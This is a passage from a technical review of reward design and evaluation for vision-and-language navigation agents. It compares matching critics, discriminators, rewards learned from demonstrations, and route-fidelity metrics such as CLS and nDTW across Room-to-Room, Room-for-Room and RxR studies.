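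This kind of practice makes sense for a household robot, which stays in one home. But it doesn't show how well an agent follows a new instruction in a new place.

The gain of 17.4 points also does not measure how well the critic chooses paths. An agent that practises in a building learns what the rooms look like, and copying any of its own attempts could make its behaviour more consistent. To isolate the critic's effect, Wang and colleagues would have needed a control in which the agent copied one of the ten attempts at random.

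Another method's results suggest that familiarity with the buildings matters a lot. Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, let an agent practise in the unseen validation buildings without any of the instructions used to evaluate it. A policy that ignored instructions generated paths through the buildings, and another network wrote instructions for them. Practising on these paths and instructions raised the agent's success rate from 35.7% to 49.1%.

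Wang and colleagues also report that self-supervised imitation reduced the gap between seen and unseen buildings from 30.7 points to 11.7. But the 30.7-point gap was measured on an agent without the improved attention mechanism or either reward. With both rewards, the gap had already fallen to 24.9 points before the agent practised in the unseen buildings.

### What the critic's score measures

The critic trained only on true pairs of instructions and paths, so it had no examples of a bad match. It can still help spot one, because predicting the words well requires learning which words go with which paths. For example, an instruction about stairs should be less probable after a path with no stairs. If the critic's predictions were accurate, comparing the instruction's probability across several paths would be a sound way to find the one it describes.

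But an agent in training also produces paths unlike any reference route, with loops, backtracking and stops in doorways. The critic was not trained on such paths, so its predictions for them may be unreliable. Because the critic's weights are fixed, the agent may also learn to produce paths that score well without matching the instruction.

The critic can also score a failed path about as highly as a successful one. In two examples from Wang and colleagues, it gave 0.53 to a path that ended exactly at the goal and 0.54 to one that ended 5.5 m away. In the failed episode, the instruction was to go down the stairs, turn left, continue to the laundry room and wait. The agent did most of this but stopped in the wrong place.

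Such a mistake can have little effect on the score because the score is averaged over words. The instruction has 21 words, and only "laundry" depends heavily on where the agent stopped. The critic can predict "room" from the word before it, and words such as "and" and "the" from grammar. If stopping in the wrong place made "laundry" ten times less probable, the score would fall by only about 10%.

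The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the critic, because the two scores are for different instructions, and some instructions are easier to predict than others. Training depends on how the critic ranks different paths for the same instruction. A reward meant to measure the match should also be fairly high for a path that follows nearly all of the instruction, and the goal reward can penalise the bad stop.

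The other four examples fit this more favourable view. Paths that ended 3.1, 5.4, 13.5 and 19.6 m from the goal scored 0.51, 0.39, 0.18 and 0.17. The critic seems to distinguish a path that went badly wrong from one that nearly worked, but these are selected cases. Across the full validation sets, successful paths scored higher on average than failed ones.

None of this shows whether the critic made the agent follow described routes more closely. Wang and colleagues measured success, distance to the goal and path length, and neither CLS nor nDTW existed yet. The winding routes of Room-for-Room would have been a better test, but Jain and colleagues seem to have run a version of the agent without the critic on them. *Transferable Representation Learning in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Huang, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes such a version, trained with imitation and the goal reward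 alone.

### Human trials of instruction generators

The critic has a similar design to the Speaker-Follower network that writes instructions for extra training data. *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (Zhao, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people could follow such instructions. Thirty-seven people made 11,886 attempts to find the goals of Room-to-Room routes, moving through the same photographs the agents use. The instructions came from Speaker-Follower, from Tan and colleagues' generator, from people, or from a program that filled in sentence templates using a list of the objects along the route. The researchers also deliberately damaged some of the human instructions. The table shows results for the seen validation routes.

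| Source of the instruction | Average words | People who reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower | 25 | 42.3% |
| Tan and colleagues' generator | 22 | 47.7% |
| Templates | 71 | 43.6% |
| Human, objects swapped | 55 | 51.3% |
| Human, directions swapped | 55 | 58.9% |
| Human, phrases moved, repeated or removed | 52 | 62.6% |
| Human | 54 | 75.1% |

In unseen buildings, people reached the goal only 35.8% of the time with the Speaker-Follower instructions and 42.3% of the time with those from Tan and colleagues' generator. They did better with human instructions, which were more than twice as long as those from the two networks. The extra length may explain part of the difference, but people also did better with human instructions that contained deliberate errors than with the generated ones.

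Zhao and colleagues didn't test the matching critic, which only scores human instructions and doesn't write its own. A network that writes poor instructions can still be useful for comparing paths. But a generator produces descriptions to which it assigns a high probability, and more than half of these descriptions failed to get people to the goal. A high probability from such a network is therefore weak evidence that an instruction fits a path.

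### Discriminators trained on mismatched pairs

A more direct approach is to train a model to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Huang, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-modal Discriminative Model for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, kept each human instruction and changed the path in one of three ways:

- **Path substitution** uses a different route from the same building.
- **Partial reordering** keeps the first and last places and shuffles those in between.
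- **Random walks** share either the start or the end of the original route but go somewhere else.

Huang and colleagues measured the discriminator's accuracy with AUC, the probability that a true pair scores higher than a mismatched one, so guessing gives 50%. After training on path substitution alone, the discriminator reached 83% on substituted paths but only 64.5% on the two harder kinds of mismatch. They explain that it could reject a substituted path by checking just the first or last place. A reward from such a model could therefore ignore the middle of the route, as a goal reward does. Training on substituted paths first and the harder mismatches afterwards raised the AUC on the harder kinds to 76.2%.

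The discriminator also combines words differently from the matching critic. Let $A_{lj}$ be the learned similarity between word $l$ and place $j$ on the path. The program computes:

$$c_l = \sum_j \operatorname{softmax}_j(A_{lj})\,A_{lj}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_l \frac{e^{-c_l}}{\sum_m e^{-c_m}}\,c_l$$

The first formula gives each word a match value $c_l$, based mostly on the places that fit it best. The second gives the most weight to the words with the lowest values, so one missing landmark can lower the score a lot. If 20 words have a value of 5 and "laundry" has a value of 1, the score is about 2.1, whereas an ordinary average would be 4.8.

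Huang and colleagues used parts of the discriminator to initialise a Speaker-Follower agent, rather than using it as a reward. The initialisation raised success in unseen buildings from 36.0% to 39.1% but lowered SPL from 29.0 to 26.8. They also used the discriminator to select machine-written instructions. An agent trained only on the best-scoring 5% did better in unseen buildings than one trained on the worst 5% (24.6% compared with 20.1%), but a random 5% gave 27.2%, probably because the random sample was more varied.

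The average scores also show a problem for any reward of this kind in a new building. The discriminator gave human instructions an average score of 0.68 in seen buildings but 0.38 in unseen ones. The latter is lower than the 0.50 average for machine-written instructions from seen buildings, many of which were garbled in the middle. The discriminator might still rank paths correctly within one building, which is what self-supervised imitation requires. Matching rewards in ordinary training avoid this problem because the agent trains only in seen buildings.

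Zhao and colleagues built a stronger discriminator, which they call a compatibility model. It turns the instruction and the path each into a list of numbers and scores how similar the two lists are. It is trained to match each instruction to its own path among all the paths in a batch, and to reject damaged paths and instructions. They tested whether it could tell which instructions had worked for people, meaning that at least two out of three people had reached the goal.

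| Task | Huang and colleagues' design: AUC | Compatibility model: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped directions | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| Swapped objects | 89.4% | 86.7% |
| One place on the path replaced | 78.0% | 89.1% |
| Middle of the path replaced by a random walk | 72.9% | 94.3% |
| Instructions that worked for people or didn't | 52.3% | 73.7% |

Huang and colleagues' design detected artificial damage well but was barely better than guessing at predicting whether people would find the goal, so success on artificial mismatches is poor evidence that a model can judge real ones. Choosing among the paths in a batch helped much more than the artificial damage did, and the compatibility model still reached 69.7% without any damaged examples.

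Zhao and colleagues suggest their model as a reward for reinforcement learning, but tested it as a filter for training data. Averaged over three runs, agents trained on the instructions it ranked highest consistently outperformed agents trained on random samples of the same size. The human trials compared different instructions for the same path, whereas a reward has to compare different paths for the same instruction. The results on damaged paths are encouraging for that purpose, but the damage is again artificial.

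*Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web* (2020) and *InstruGen* (2024) use matching scores to choose among paths the agent has already proposed. The score affects which path the agent takes but not how its policy is trained, and the candidates must be available before the agent commits to one. Φ-Nav's alignment weight is also a learned matching score, but it weights an imitation loss.

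### Rewards learned from demonstrations

A reward can also measure whether the agent behaves like the expert. Wang, Wu and Shen (2020), in *Soft Expert Reward Learning for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, trained a small network to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. Both networks take the agent's view, the instruction and an action as input. The small network trains only on the expert's steps, so its error should be small for steps like those and large for unfamiliar ones. The agent receives a reward of +2 if the error is below a threshold and −2 if it is above.

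This reward depends on the instruction, but it helps little once the agent is lost, because a correct step back to the route may look just as unfamiliar as another wrong step. A second new reward is the agent's own estimate of its progress towards the goal, which it learns from the true distances. The program multiplies both rewards by 0.1 and adds them to the goal reward.

| Reward | Unseen: success | Unseen: SPL |
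|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 49% | 45 |
| With expert similarity | 52% | 48 |
| With estimated progress | 53% | 46 |
| With both | 56% | 48 |

Wang, Wu and Shen's baseline is their own version of Tan and colleagues' agent, and it did worse than the original. Compared with the original's published results of 52% success and an SPL of 48, the new agent's gain in success is 4 points instead of 7, and its SPL doesn't improve. On the test set, the new agent reached 53% success and the original 51%.

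Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward that would explain the demonstrations. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, trained a network to produce a reward $r_\theta$ from the agent's view, its action and a command. For each task, a planner with the full map computes the best behaviour under the current reward, and the program changes the reward in the direction:

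$$\sum_{s,a} \left(\rho_{\text{expert}}(s,a) - \rho_\theta(s,a)\right) \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a)$$

$\rho_{\text{expert}}$ is how often the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho_\theta$ is how often the planner does. If the expert in the ring goes from A to B but the planner takes the shortcut to E, the update raises the reward for going to B and lowers it for going to E. Given demonstrations that follow the described routes, the method could therefore learn to reward taking the route as well as reaching the goal.

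However, Fu and colleagues' commands came from templates such as "go to X" and "move X to Y", and did not describe routes. The table shows success in simulated houses that were new to the model. The bottom row gives results for a network trained directly on the true rewards.

| Reward | Planner with the full map | Trial and error with hints | Trial and error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from demonstrations | 36.4% | 14.9% | 8.0% |
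| Learned from true rewards | 65.7% | 57.5% | 9.2% |

An agent trained to copy the best actions succeeded in 8.5% of tasks. A planner using the learned reward did much better, but it had a map of the new house, which the copying agent lacked. Without the map, an agent learning by trial and error did no better than the copying agent. Even when the agent received extra rewards computed from the map as hints, the reward learned from demonstrations was much harder to use than the one learned from true rewards. Fu and colleagues suggest that small random variations in the learned reward misled the agent before it found the large reward at the goal.

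Zhou and Small applied inverse reinforcement learning to the human instructions in Room-to-Room. Given an instruction, their discriminator compares single steps from the expert and the agent, and supplies the agent's reward. Training uses neither the goal's position nor a planner's corrections. They also report spreads, which are about one percentage point for most results.

In unseen buildings, agents trained by plain imitation succeeded in 30.0% of episodes and those trained with the learned reward in 30.8%, a difference within the spread of results. Success rose to 35.7% only when training also included machine-written instructions for both the expert's routes and the agent's own paths. A reward based only on whether the agent reached the correct destination did worse than imitation, at 25.3%.

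One test shows how a learned matching reward can fail. The discriminator was given machine-written instructions for the agent's paths only as examples of good matches, so it learned to recognise machine-written text and reward it highly, whatever the agent did. The agent's success rate in seen buildings fell from 44.9% to 42.7%. When the bad examples also included machine-written instructions, the discriminator could no longer rely on the style of the text, and the success rate rose to 50.4%.

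## Rewards for staying on the described route

A matching reward relies on a learned model, whose errors on unusual paths are hard to predict. A fidelity reward avoids this problem by comparing the agent's path directly with the reference route. The comparison is exact, but it requires a recorded route for every training instruction, and only that route counts as fully correct.

### CLS: coverage and length

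Jain and colleagues designed CLS (coverage weighted by length score) as a counterpart to SPL. It replaces success with coverage of the route, and the shortest distance with the length expected for that coverage. For a reference route $R$ with $|R|$ viewpoints and an agent's path $P$:

$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} e^{-d(r,P)/d_{th}}, \qquad \mathrm{EPL} = \mathrm{PC}\cdot \mathrm{len}(R)$$

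$$\mathrm{LS} = \frac{\mathrm{EPL}}{\mathrm{EPL} + |\mathrm{EPL} - \mathrm{len}(P)|}, \qquad \mathrm{CLS} = \mathrm{PC}\cdot\mathrm{LS}$$

PC is the path coverage, EPL is the expected path length, and LS is the length score. $d(r,P)$ is the distance through the graph from viewpoint $r$ to the nearest viewpoint on the agent's path, and $d_{th}$ is the 3 m success threshold. A viewpoint the agent visits adds 1 to the sum, one 4 m from the path adds 0.26, and one 8 m from it adds 0.07.

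In the ring of five viewpoints, the instruction describes the route A-B-C-D-E, and the shortcut goes directly from A to E. It visits A and E but gets no closer than 4 m to B and D and 8 m to C. Its coverage is therefore (1 + 0.26 + 0.07 + 0.26 + 1)/5, or 0.52. An agent that covered 52% of a 16 m route should have walked about 8.3 m, but this one walked 4 m, which gives a length score of 0.66. CLS is 0.52 × 0.66, or 0.34.

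### nDTW: distance in order

Coverage doesn't depend on the order in which the agent visits the viewpoints. Magalhaes and Jain give the example of a robot told to pick up the newspaper at the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. A robot that makes the same round trip in reverse reaches the bedroom without the newspaper but still gets a perfect CLS.

Their alternative uses dynamic time warping (DTW), an older method for comparing sequences such as speech recordings. The program pairs points on the two paths, starting with both first points and ending with both last points. Every point needs at least one partner, and the pairing can never go backwards along either path. DTW is the smallest total distance between partners that these rules allow. The program finds it by filling in a table, where $r_i$ is the $i$th point on the reference route and $q_j$ the $j$th point on the agent's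 path:

$$C_{i,j} = d(r_i, q_j) + \min(C_{i-1,j},\ C_{i,j-1},\ C_{i-1,j-1})$$

The last entry is the DTW distance. Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW) converts it to a score between 0 and 1, and SDTW sets that score to zero if the episode failed:

$$\mathrm{nDTW} = \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{DTW}(R,P)}{|R|\, d_{th}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SDTW} = S \cdot \mathrm{nDTW}$$

For the shortcut in the ring, B pairs with A (4 m), C with either end (8 m) and D with E (4 m). The total is 16 m, so nDTW is $e^{-16/15}$, or 0.34.

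| Path in the ring | SPL | CLS | nDTW | SDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C-D-E, as instructed | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A-E, the shortcut | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| A-B-A-E, turning back | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A-B-C-D, stopping early | 0 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0 |
| A, never moving | 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0 |

An agent that never moves still scores about 0.2 on both CLS and nDTW, so low scores on either measure are not very informative. If the instruction described a full circle from A back to A, an agent that went round the wrong way would get a CLS of 1 but an nDTW of only 0.26.

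### Room-for-Room

Room-to-Room is poorly suited to testing a fidelity reward because all its routes are shortest paths. Jain and colleagues built Room-for-Room (R4R) from its routes and instructions. A program joins two routes wherever one ends close to the start of the other, adding the shortest connecting path if the two points differ. It also joins their instructions in every combination, so two routes with three instructions each give nine combined instructions.

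The reference routes in the unseen validation set average 20.2 m, while the shortest paths from start to goal average 10.1 m. Some routes return almost to where they began. The set has 45,162 instructions, but they cover only about 5,000 pairs of routes, made from 783 original routes in 11 buildings.

Joining routes also produces some odd instructions. One of Jain and colleagues' examples tells the agent to go out of the door and wait, then to turn round and enter the bedroom. When two routes needed a connecting path, the instructions don't describe that part.

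### The first comparison of rewards

Jain and colleagues trained their version of Wang and colleagues' agent, without the matching critic, on each dataset with each of two rewards. The first was the standard goal reward, with a bonus of 1 for success. The second, a fidelity reward, was zero until the end of the episode, when the agent received its CLS, plus 1 if it had succeeded. Adding a reward for the change in CLS at every step made no noticeable difference.

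In the ring, with a discount of 0.95, the fidelity reward is 1.63 for the instructed route and 1.27 for the shortcut. From B, it is 1.71 for continuing and 1.50 for turning back. The fidelity reward therefore favours the instructed route at both viewpoints where the goal reward favours the shortcut.

This assumes that the agent can complete the route. Suppose it stops at D whenever it fails, earning 0.76. Ignoring the discount, the shortcut, which earns 1.34, then has the higher expected reward unless the agent completes the route at least 47% of the time. A fidelity reward can therefore still teach a weak agent to take shortcuts.

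The table shows results in unseen buildings, with CLS on a scale of 0 to 100. The random walker moves to a random neighbour at each step.

| Dataset | Agent | Success | SPL | CLS | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-for-Room | Goal reward | 28.6% | 10.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 m |
| Room-for-Room | Fidelity reward | 26.1% | 7.7 | 34.6 | 28.5 m |
| Room-for-Room | Random walker | 13.8% | 2.2 | 22.3 | 23.6 m |
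| Room-to-Room | Goal reward | 41.1% | 32.7 | 47.4 | 14.8 m |
| Room-to-Room | Fidelity reward | 40.8% | 35.1 | 50.9 | 13.2 m |
| Room-to-Room | Random walker | 5.2% | 4.0 | 29.0 | 9.3 m |

On Room-for-Room, the fidelity reward raised CLS, a measure of how closely the agent follows the described route, by 14.2 points in unseen buildings compared with the goal-oriented reward, but lowered the success rate by 2.5 points. In seen buildings, it raised CLS from 40.4 to 55.3. On Room-to-Room, the two rewards gave similar results, as expected when the described route is also the shortest.

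The goal-rewarded agent had a lower CLS on Room-for-Room than the random walker. The agent's paths averaged 32.5 m, more than three times the shortest distance to the goal, so it was mostly wandering rather than heading straight there.

CLS penalises wandering heavily, because the formula reduces to $\mathrm{PC}^2 \cdot \mathrm{len}(R)/\mathrm{len}(P)$ when a path is longer than expected. If every path and route had its average length, the reported scores would imply coverage of about 57% for the goal-rewarded agent, 51% for the random walker and 70% for the fidelity-rewarded agent. On this rough estimate, the goal-rewarded agent covered slightly more of the route than the random walker and scored lower only because it walked further. The fidelity reward increased coverage and shortened the paths.

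### Rewarding every step

Magalhaes and Jain ran a second comparison with their own implementation of the agent. Their fidelity reward for each move is the resulting change in nDTW, measured against the whole reference route. A successful agent also gets a final reward of $1 - d/3$, where $d$ is its remaining distance to the goal in metres.

The changes in nDTW add up to the final score minus the starting score. In the ring, the four instructed moves earn 0.06, 0.19, 0.32 and 0.23, and the shortcut's only move earns 0.14. The shortcut looks better at the first step because it takes the agent to a point that the route reaches later, but the instructed route earns more over the whole episode (1.54 compared with 1.09 at a discount of 0.95, including the final reward). A method that compared single steps, as TAMP-Nav's step advantage does, would favour the shortcut even with this reward.

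On Room-for-Room, the agents trained with the goal reward and the fidelity reward had about the same success rate (28.7% and 28.5%). The fidelity reward raised CLS only from 33.4 to 35.4 and nDTW from 26.9 to 30.4. On Room-to-Room, it raised CLS from 53.5 to 57.5 and nDTW from 54.4 to 58.3. The gains were at least as large on Room-to-Room, where the described route is also the shortest path, so much of the benefit probably came from less wandering rather than from resisting shortcuts.

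Dividing SDTW by the success rate gives the average nDTW of successful episodes. On Room-to-Room, this average was 0.83 with the goal reward and 0.86 with the fidelity reward. On Room-for-Room, it was 0.40 and 0.44, respectively. Even with the fidelity reward, successful episodes on Room-for-Room were on average not much closer to the described route than the shortcut is in the ring.

### The human ranking study

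To check that nDTW measures something people care about, Magalhaes and Jain asked nine people to rank paths. Each of the 505 questions showed one blue path and five orange ones on a randomly generated grid. Participants were asked which orange path they would prefer a robot to take if they had told it to take the blue one.

For each question, the researchers checked which score agreed better with the human ranking. Leaving out ties, nDTW agreed better than CLS on 162 questions and worse on 46. It agreed better than the final distance to the goal on 254 questions and worse on 9. In a separate set of questions for measures that require success, SDTW agreed better than SPL on 219 and worse on 17.

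This is good evidence that nDTW captures how people judge the similarity of two paths. It doesn't show that people want a robot to follow the reference route, because the question assumed the raters had asked for that route. They saw no buildings or written instructions, so they had no reason to consider another path acceptable.

### Why the comparisons disagree

*BabyWalk* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) provides a third comparison, using another implementation of the same agent and the same type of fidelity reward as Jain and colleagues. Its agents first trained on additional machine-written instructions. All the results below are for unseen buildings in Room-for-Room.

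| Comparison | Reward | Success | SPL | CLS | nDTW | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Goal | 28.6% | 10.2 | 20.4 | Not reported | 32.5 m |
| Jain and colleagues | Fidelity (CLS) | 26.1% | 7.7 | 34.6 | Not reported | 28.5 m |
| Magalhaes and Jain | Goal | 28.7% | 15.0 | 33.4 | 26.9 | Not reported |
| Magalhaes and Jain | Fidelity (nDTW) | 28.5% | 21.4 | 35.4 | 30.4 | Not reported |
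| Zhu and colleagues | Goal | 28.7% | 22.1 | 36.3 | 31.3 | 12.3 m |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fidelity (CLS) | 24.7% | 11.6 | 39.2 | 31.3 | 26.4 m |

The results differ mainly in how poorly the goal-rewarded agents perform. Their CLS scores range over 16 points, while the fidelity-rewarded agents' scores lie within 5 points of each other. Jain and colleagues' large gain depends on an unusually weak goal-rewarded baseline, which the two later comparisons did not reproduce.

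The goal-rewarded agents also failed in different ways. Jain and colleagues' agent wandered for 32.5 m, while Zhu and colleagues report that theirs often took shortcuts, which fits its average path of 12.3 m. Both agents have low CLS, but only the wandering one has low SPL. This helps explain why the fidelity reward lowered SPL in two comparisons and raised it in the third. Magalhaes and Jain attribute their SPL increase to path lengths closer to the reference routes' lengths rather than to better fidelity.

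One known difference between the first two comparisons is the penalty for failure. Jain and colleagues' goal reward gives 0 for a failed episode, while Magalhaes and Jain's gives −1. This doubles the difference in final reward between a correct stop and a wrong one, which could teach an agent to stop more carefully, but the success rates were almost identical. A penalty can also encourage wandering, because an agent that expects to fail loses less, after discounting, by failing later. Yet the goal-rewarded agent with the penalty seems to have wandered less, since it had a higher SPL at nearly the same success rate. The penalty is a possible explanation but not an obvious one, and nobody has tested it separately.

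The measured benefit also depends on which score is used for evaluation. Jain and colleagues rewarded CLS and then measured improvement in CLS. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the same kind of reward raised CLS by 2.9 points but left nDTW unchanged, while success fell by 4 points. The successful episodes followed the described route more closely, with their average nDTW rising from 0.46 to 0.55, but there were fewer of them. No comparison reports the spread over repeated training runs, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

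On the same dataset, Kurita and Cho's standard agent, trained only by teacher forcing, had a higher CLS (44.6) than all three fidelity-rewarded agents in the table, though it succeeded less often. Teacher forcing already trains an agent to copy reference routes, so a fidelity reward has to improve on that baseline.

### Longer routes and shorter instructions

Zhu and colleagues' agent, BabyWalk, splits a long instruction into short ones and keeps a summary of what it has done. It first learns to follow the short instructions by student forcing. During reinforcement learning, it then starts near the end of the route with only the last short instruction to complete, then the last two, and so on up to four. The reward is success plus CLS.

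| BabyWalk training on Room-for-Room | Success | CLS | nDTW | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 24.7% | 27.9 | 24.3 | 43.4 m |
| With reinforcement on whole instructions | 25.0% | 45.5 | 34.4 | 22.8 m |
| With gradually longer tasks | 27.3% | 49.4 | 39.6 | 19.0 m |

Reinforcement learning with the fidelity reward hardly changed the success rate but nearly halved the path length. The same rough calculation suggests that coverage fell from about 77% to 72%, so the jump in CLS came from less wandering. Successful episodes also followed the route more closely. Their average nDTW rose from 0.45 to 0.54, and to 0.63 with gradually longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues didn't train BabyWalk with a goal reward, which might also have shortened the paths.

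The two simpler agents from the comparison were also tested on instructions for three or four routes joined together. The fidelity-rewarded agent's lead in CLS over the goal-rewarded agent grew from 2.9 points on Room-for-Room to 6.5 on three routes and 7.0 on four. On single Room-to-Room routes, however, it scored 9.9 points lower. The fidelity reward seems to have taught it to keep going, which helps on long routes but hurts on short ones.

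### Mixing fidelity with progress

*VLN BERT* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) keeps a goal reward and adds nDTW to it. Its agent, Recurrent VLN-BERT, is a network pretrained on images and text that passes a summary of its state from one step to the next. The goal reward is 1 for each move that brings the agent closer to the goal, −1 for any other move, and 2 or −2 at the end for success or failure.

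Because this reward counts moves rather than metres, an agent could earn extra reward by circling, with one long move away from the goal and several short ones back. Hong and colleagues therefore added the change in nDTW at each step and twice the final nDTW after a success. They also penalised walking away after coming within 1 m of the goal.

Without a discount, the combined reward in the ring is 4.80 for the instructed route and 3.83 for the shortcut. With the discount of 0.9 used by Tan and colleagues, whose approach to rewarding progress Hong and colleagues followed, the shortcut earns more, at 3.56 compared with 2.92. Adding a fidelity term does not guarantee that the instructed route earns the highest reward, because the progress reward still penalises the first two moves on that route immediately.

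Adding the nDTW terms and the stopping penalty raised success in unseen Room-to-Room buildings by 0.4 points for one version of the agent and 0.6 for another, and shortened paths by just under a metre in both. Hong and colleagues describe the gain as slight. They tested these additions only together, on routes that are all shortest paths, and didn't report nDTW or CLS.

### Fidelity on RxR-CE

RxR-CE is a better test, since its routes often avoid the shortest path. Ye and colleagues used this reward for ETP-R1 there:

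$$R = \mathrm{nDTW} + \mathrm{SDTW} + \mathrm{gSPL} - d/6$$

gSPL is SPL with the reference route's length in place of the shortest distance, and $d$ is the final distance to the goal. In the ring, the instructed route earns 3 and the shortcut 1.69, so the preference for the route is strong. It also doesn't depend on a discount, because GRPO scores the whole episode at once.

Training with this reward raised nDTW by 1.5 points and SDTW by 1.9. The average nDTW rose only from 0.83 to 0.84 in successful episodes and stayed at about 0.37 in failed ones. About half of the overall rise in nDTW came from more episodes succeeding. Ye and colleagues didn't try a goal reward on RxR-CE, so the contribution of the fidelity terms is unknown.

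*SimpleVLN* used a different model to test a reward much like the gSPL term alone. On RxR-CE, this reward led to a lower success rate than a reward for success only. Neither reward compares the agent's route with the described one, so the result isn't evidence for or against the nDTW terms.

*GN0* rewards the agent for matching a reference trajectory in position and heading, taking the correct first action, and avoiding collisions. Reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement unless DAgger training came first, probably because the most likely actions already had such high probability that the model rarely sampled others. Such a reward keeps an agent on the described route only if the reference trajectory follows that route.

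A model can follow a described route closely without navigation training. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, gave OpenAI's general-purpose model a camera view and basic movement commands. At its highest reasoning setting, it averaged a success rate of 81.3% and an nDTW of 74.0 over three runs of 100 R2R-CE episodes. In each run, half of the successful paths had an nDTW above 90. These are Room-to-Room routes, though, so the result doesn't show what the model would do if a shortcut were available.

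### Should the route count?

One argument against fidelity scores such as CLS and nDTW is that they compare an agent's path with the reference route even when its instruction didn't describe that route. Anderson and colleagues told the workers who wrote the instructions that the robot only had to reach the goal, and they left the path out of their scoring. The three instructions for a route can also differ widely in detail, though they share one reference route.

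Jain and colleagues require that only the reference route get a perfect score. That makes the measure unambiguous, but the requirement is justified only if no other route is fully correct, which is the point in dispute. If someone asks a household robot to go to the kitchen, two routes may be equally good, and the person may have no particular one in mind.

An agent can also depart from the reference path because it is trying to follow the instruction. In one of Dai and colleagues' episodes, the instruction led from a kitchen through a small living area to a bedroom on the left. The model reached a bedroom, checked whether its route matched the instruction, went back to the kitchen and took the correct route. It stopped 0.7 m from the goal, but its nDTW was only 27.5, lower than that of the shortcut in the ring. A fidelity reward would have penalised the model for its earlier wrong turn even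 though it corrected the mistake.

The score also depends on how the program measures distance. Magalhaes and Jain allow straight-line distances for some uses, but with these, an agent that walked along the wrong side of a wall, always 1 m from the route, would score 0.72. Distances through the graph avoid this because they include the way round the wall.

These objections are strongest for Room-to-Room. On Room-for-Room, even a loose reading of the instruction rules out most shortcuts. Each half of the instruction was written to take a robot to a particular place, so an agent that skips the first place misses half the task, whatever route the writer had in mind. The reference route is still stricter than necessary, since the agent could visit both places by other paths. RxR's long descriptions leave the agent much less freedom. Ye and colleagues use a goal reward for R2R-CE and a fidelity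 reward for RxR-CE, which matches this distinction.

Some instructions are also meant to keep an agent away from certain places. Jain and colleagues mention games in which the route avoids a trap, and rescue robots for which the direct path might lead into an area more likely to collapse. An agent that takes the shortcut in these cases has failed even if it reaches the goal, and neither success nor SPL would reflect that failure.

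This argument supports measuring the route, but a fidelity reward enforces prohibitions only weakly. If the passage between A and E in the ring is unsafe, an agent that takes it still earns 1.34 out of a possible 2 under Jain and colleagues' reward. The penalty depends only on how far the agent was from the route, so a harmless detour through an empty room can lower the reward as much as one through the dangerous area. If an instruction is meant to keep the agent out of a place, a reward would have to directly penalise entering it, and the reference route doesn't show which places to avoid.

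## Tests of whether trained agents use the instruction

CLS and nDTW measure which path an agent took, but not whether the instruction determined that path. Suppose an agent in the ring always walks from A through B, C and D to E, because most of its training routes ran along corridors like this one. If the instruction describes that route, the agent succeeds with an nDTW of 1. But it would walk the same way if it were told to go straight from A to E.

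The only way to tell whether an agent uses the instruction is to change the words while keeping the building and starting point fixed. If the agent's actions stay the same, the words didn't determine them. If the actions change, the words had some influence, but it may not be the right one, since a garbled instruction can also disturb an agent that never understood the original. Replacing the instruction with one that describes another possible route is more informative, because the experimenter then knows which actions would be correct.

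The routes are so regular that an agent that tends to keep moving efficiently in one direction can follow long stretches of even a winding route without the instruction. *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhou, Liu and Mu, 2021) points out that on Room-to-Room the start and the goal almost always determine the whole route. The paper also divides longer routes into pieces that are each a shortest path. Room-for-Room (R4R) routes had about 0.21 pieces per step and RxR routes 0.25, compared with 0.79 for random routes in the same buildings.

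### Removing the words

Jain and colleagues trained agents with a goal reward or a fidelity reward, then tested them with the full instruction, with only its last five tokens (words or punctuation marks), and with no instruction. The table gives success rate and CLS on R4R. A random walker has a success rate of 13.8% and a CLS of 22.3 in unseen buildings, and 13.1% and 23.1 in seen ones.

| Buildings | Reward | Full instruction | Last five tokens | No instruction |
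|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | Goal | 28.6%, 20.4 | 23.4%, 20.4 | 19.0%, 17.4 |
| Unseen | Fidelity | 26.1%, 34.6 | 18.9%, 25.3 | 15.5%, 23.0 |
| Seen | Goal | 55.5%, 40.4 | 26.4%, 35.1 | 20.7%, 33.3 |
| Seen | Fidelity | 52.6%, 55.3 | 24.8%, 39.3 | 12.1%, 37.2 |

In unseen buildings, removing the instruction lowered CLS by 3.0 points for the goal-rewarded agent and 11.6 for the fidelity-rewarded one. Jain and colleagues conclude that the fidelity reward makes an agent rely more on language.

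However, the goal-rewarded agent had little CLS to lose in unseen buildings, since it scored below the random walker even with the full instruction. The seen buildings are a fairer test because both agents started above the random walker there. The goal-rewarded agent led by 17.3 points and lost 7.1, while the fidelity-rewarded agent led by 32.2 and lost 18.1. Those losses are 41% and 56% of the two leads, so the contrast remains but is much weaker than in unseen buildings.

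Removing the instruction lowered success rates in unseen buildings by similar amounts, 9.6 points with the goal reward and 10.6 with the fidelity reward. The goal-rewarded agent lost a third of its successes, so it must have been using the instruction to find the goal.

Some of the fidelity-rewarded agent's advantage also did not depend on language. In unseen buildings, it had a higher CLS without any instruction (23.0) than the goal-rewarded agent had with the full instruction (20.4). It led by 14.2 points when both agents had the instruction and by 5.6 when neither did, so about 40% of its lead came from habits such as walking less, which CLS rewards. Without an instruction, it walked 22.8 m on average, while the goal-rewarded agent walked 34.0 m.

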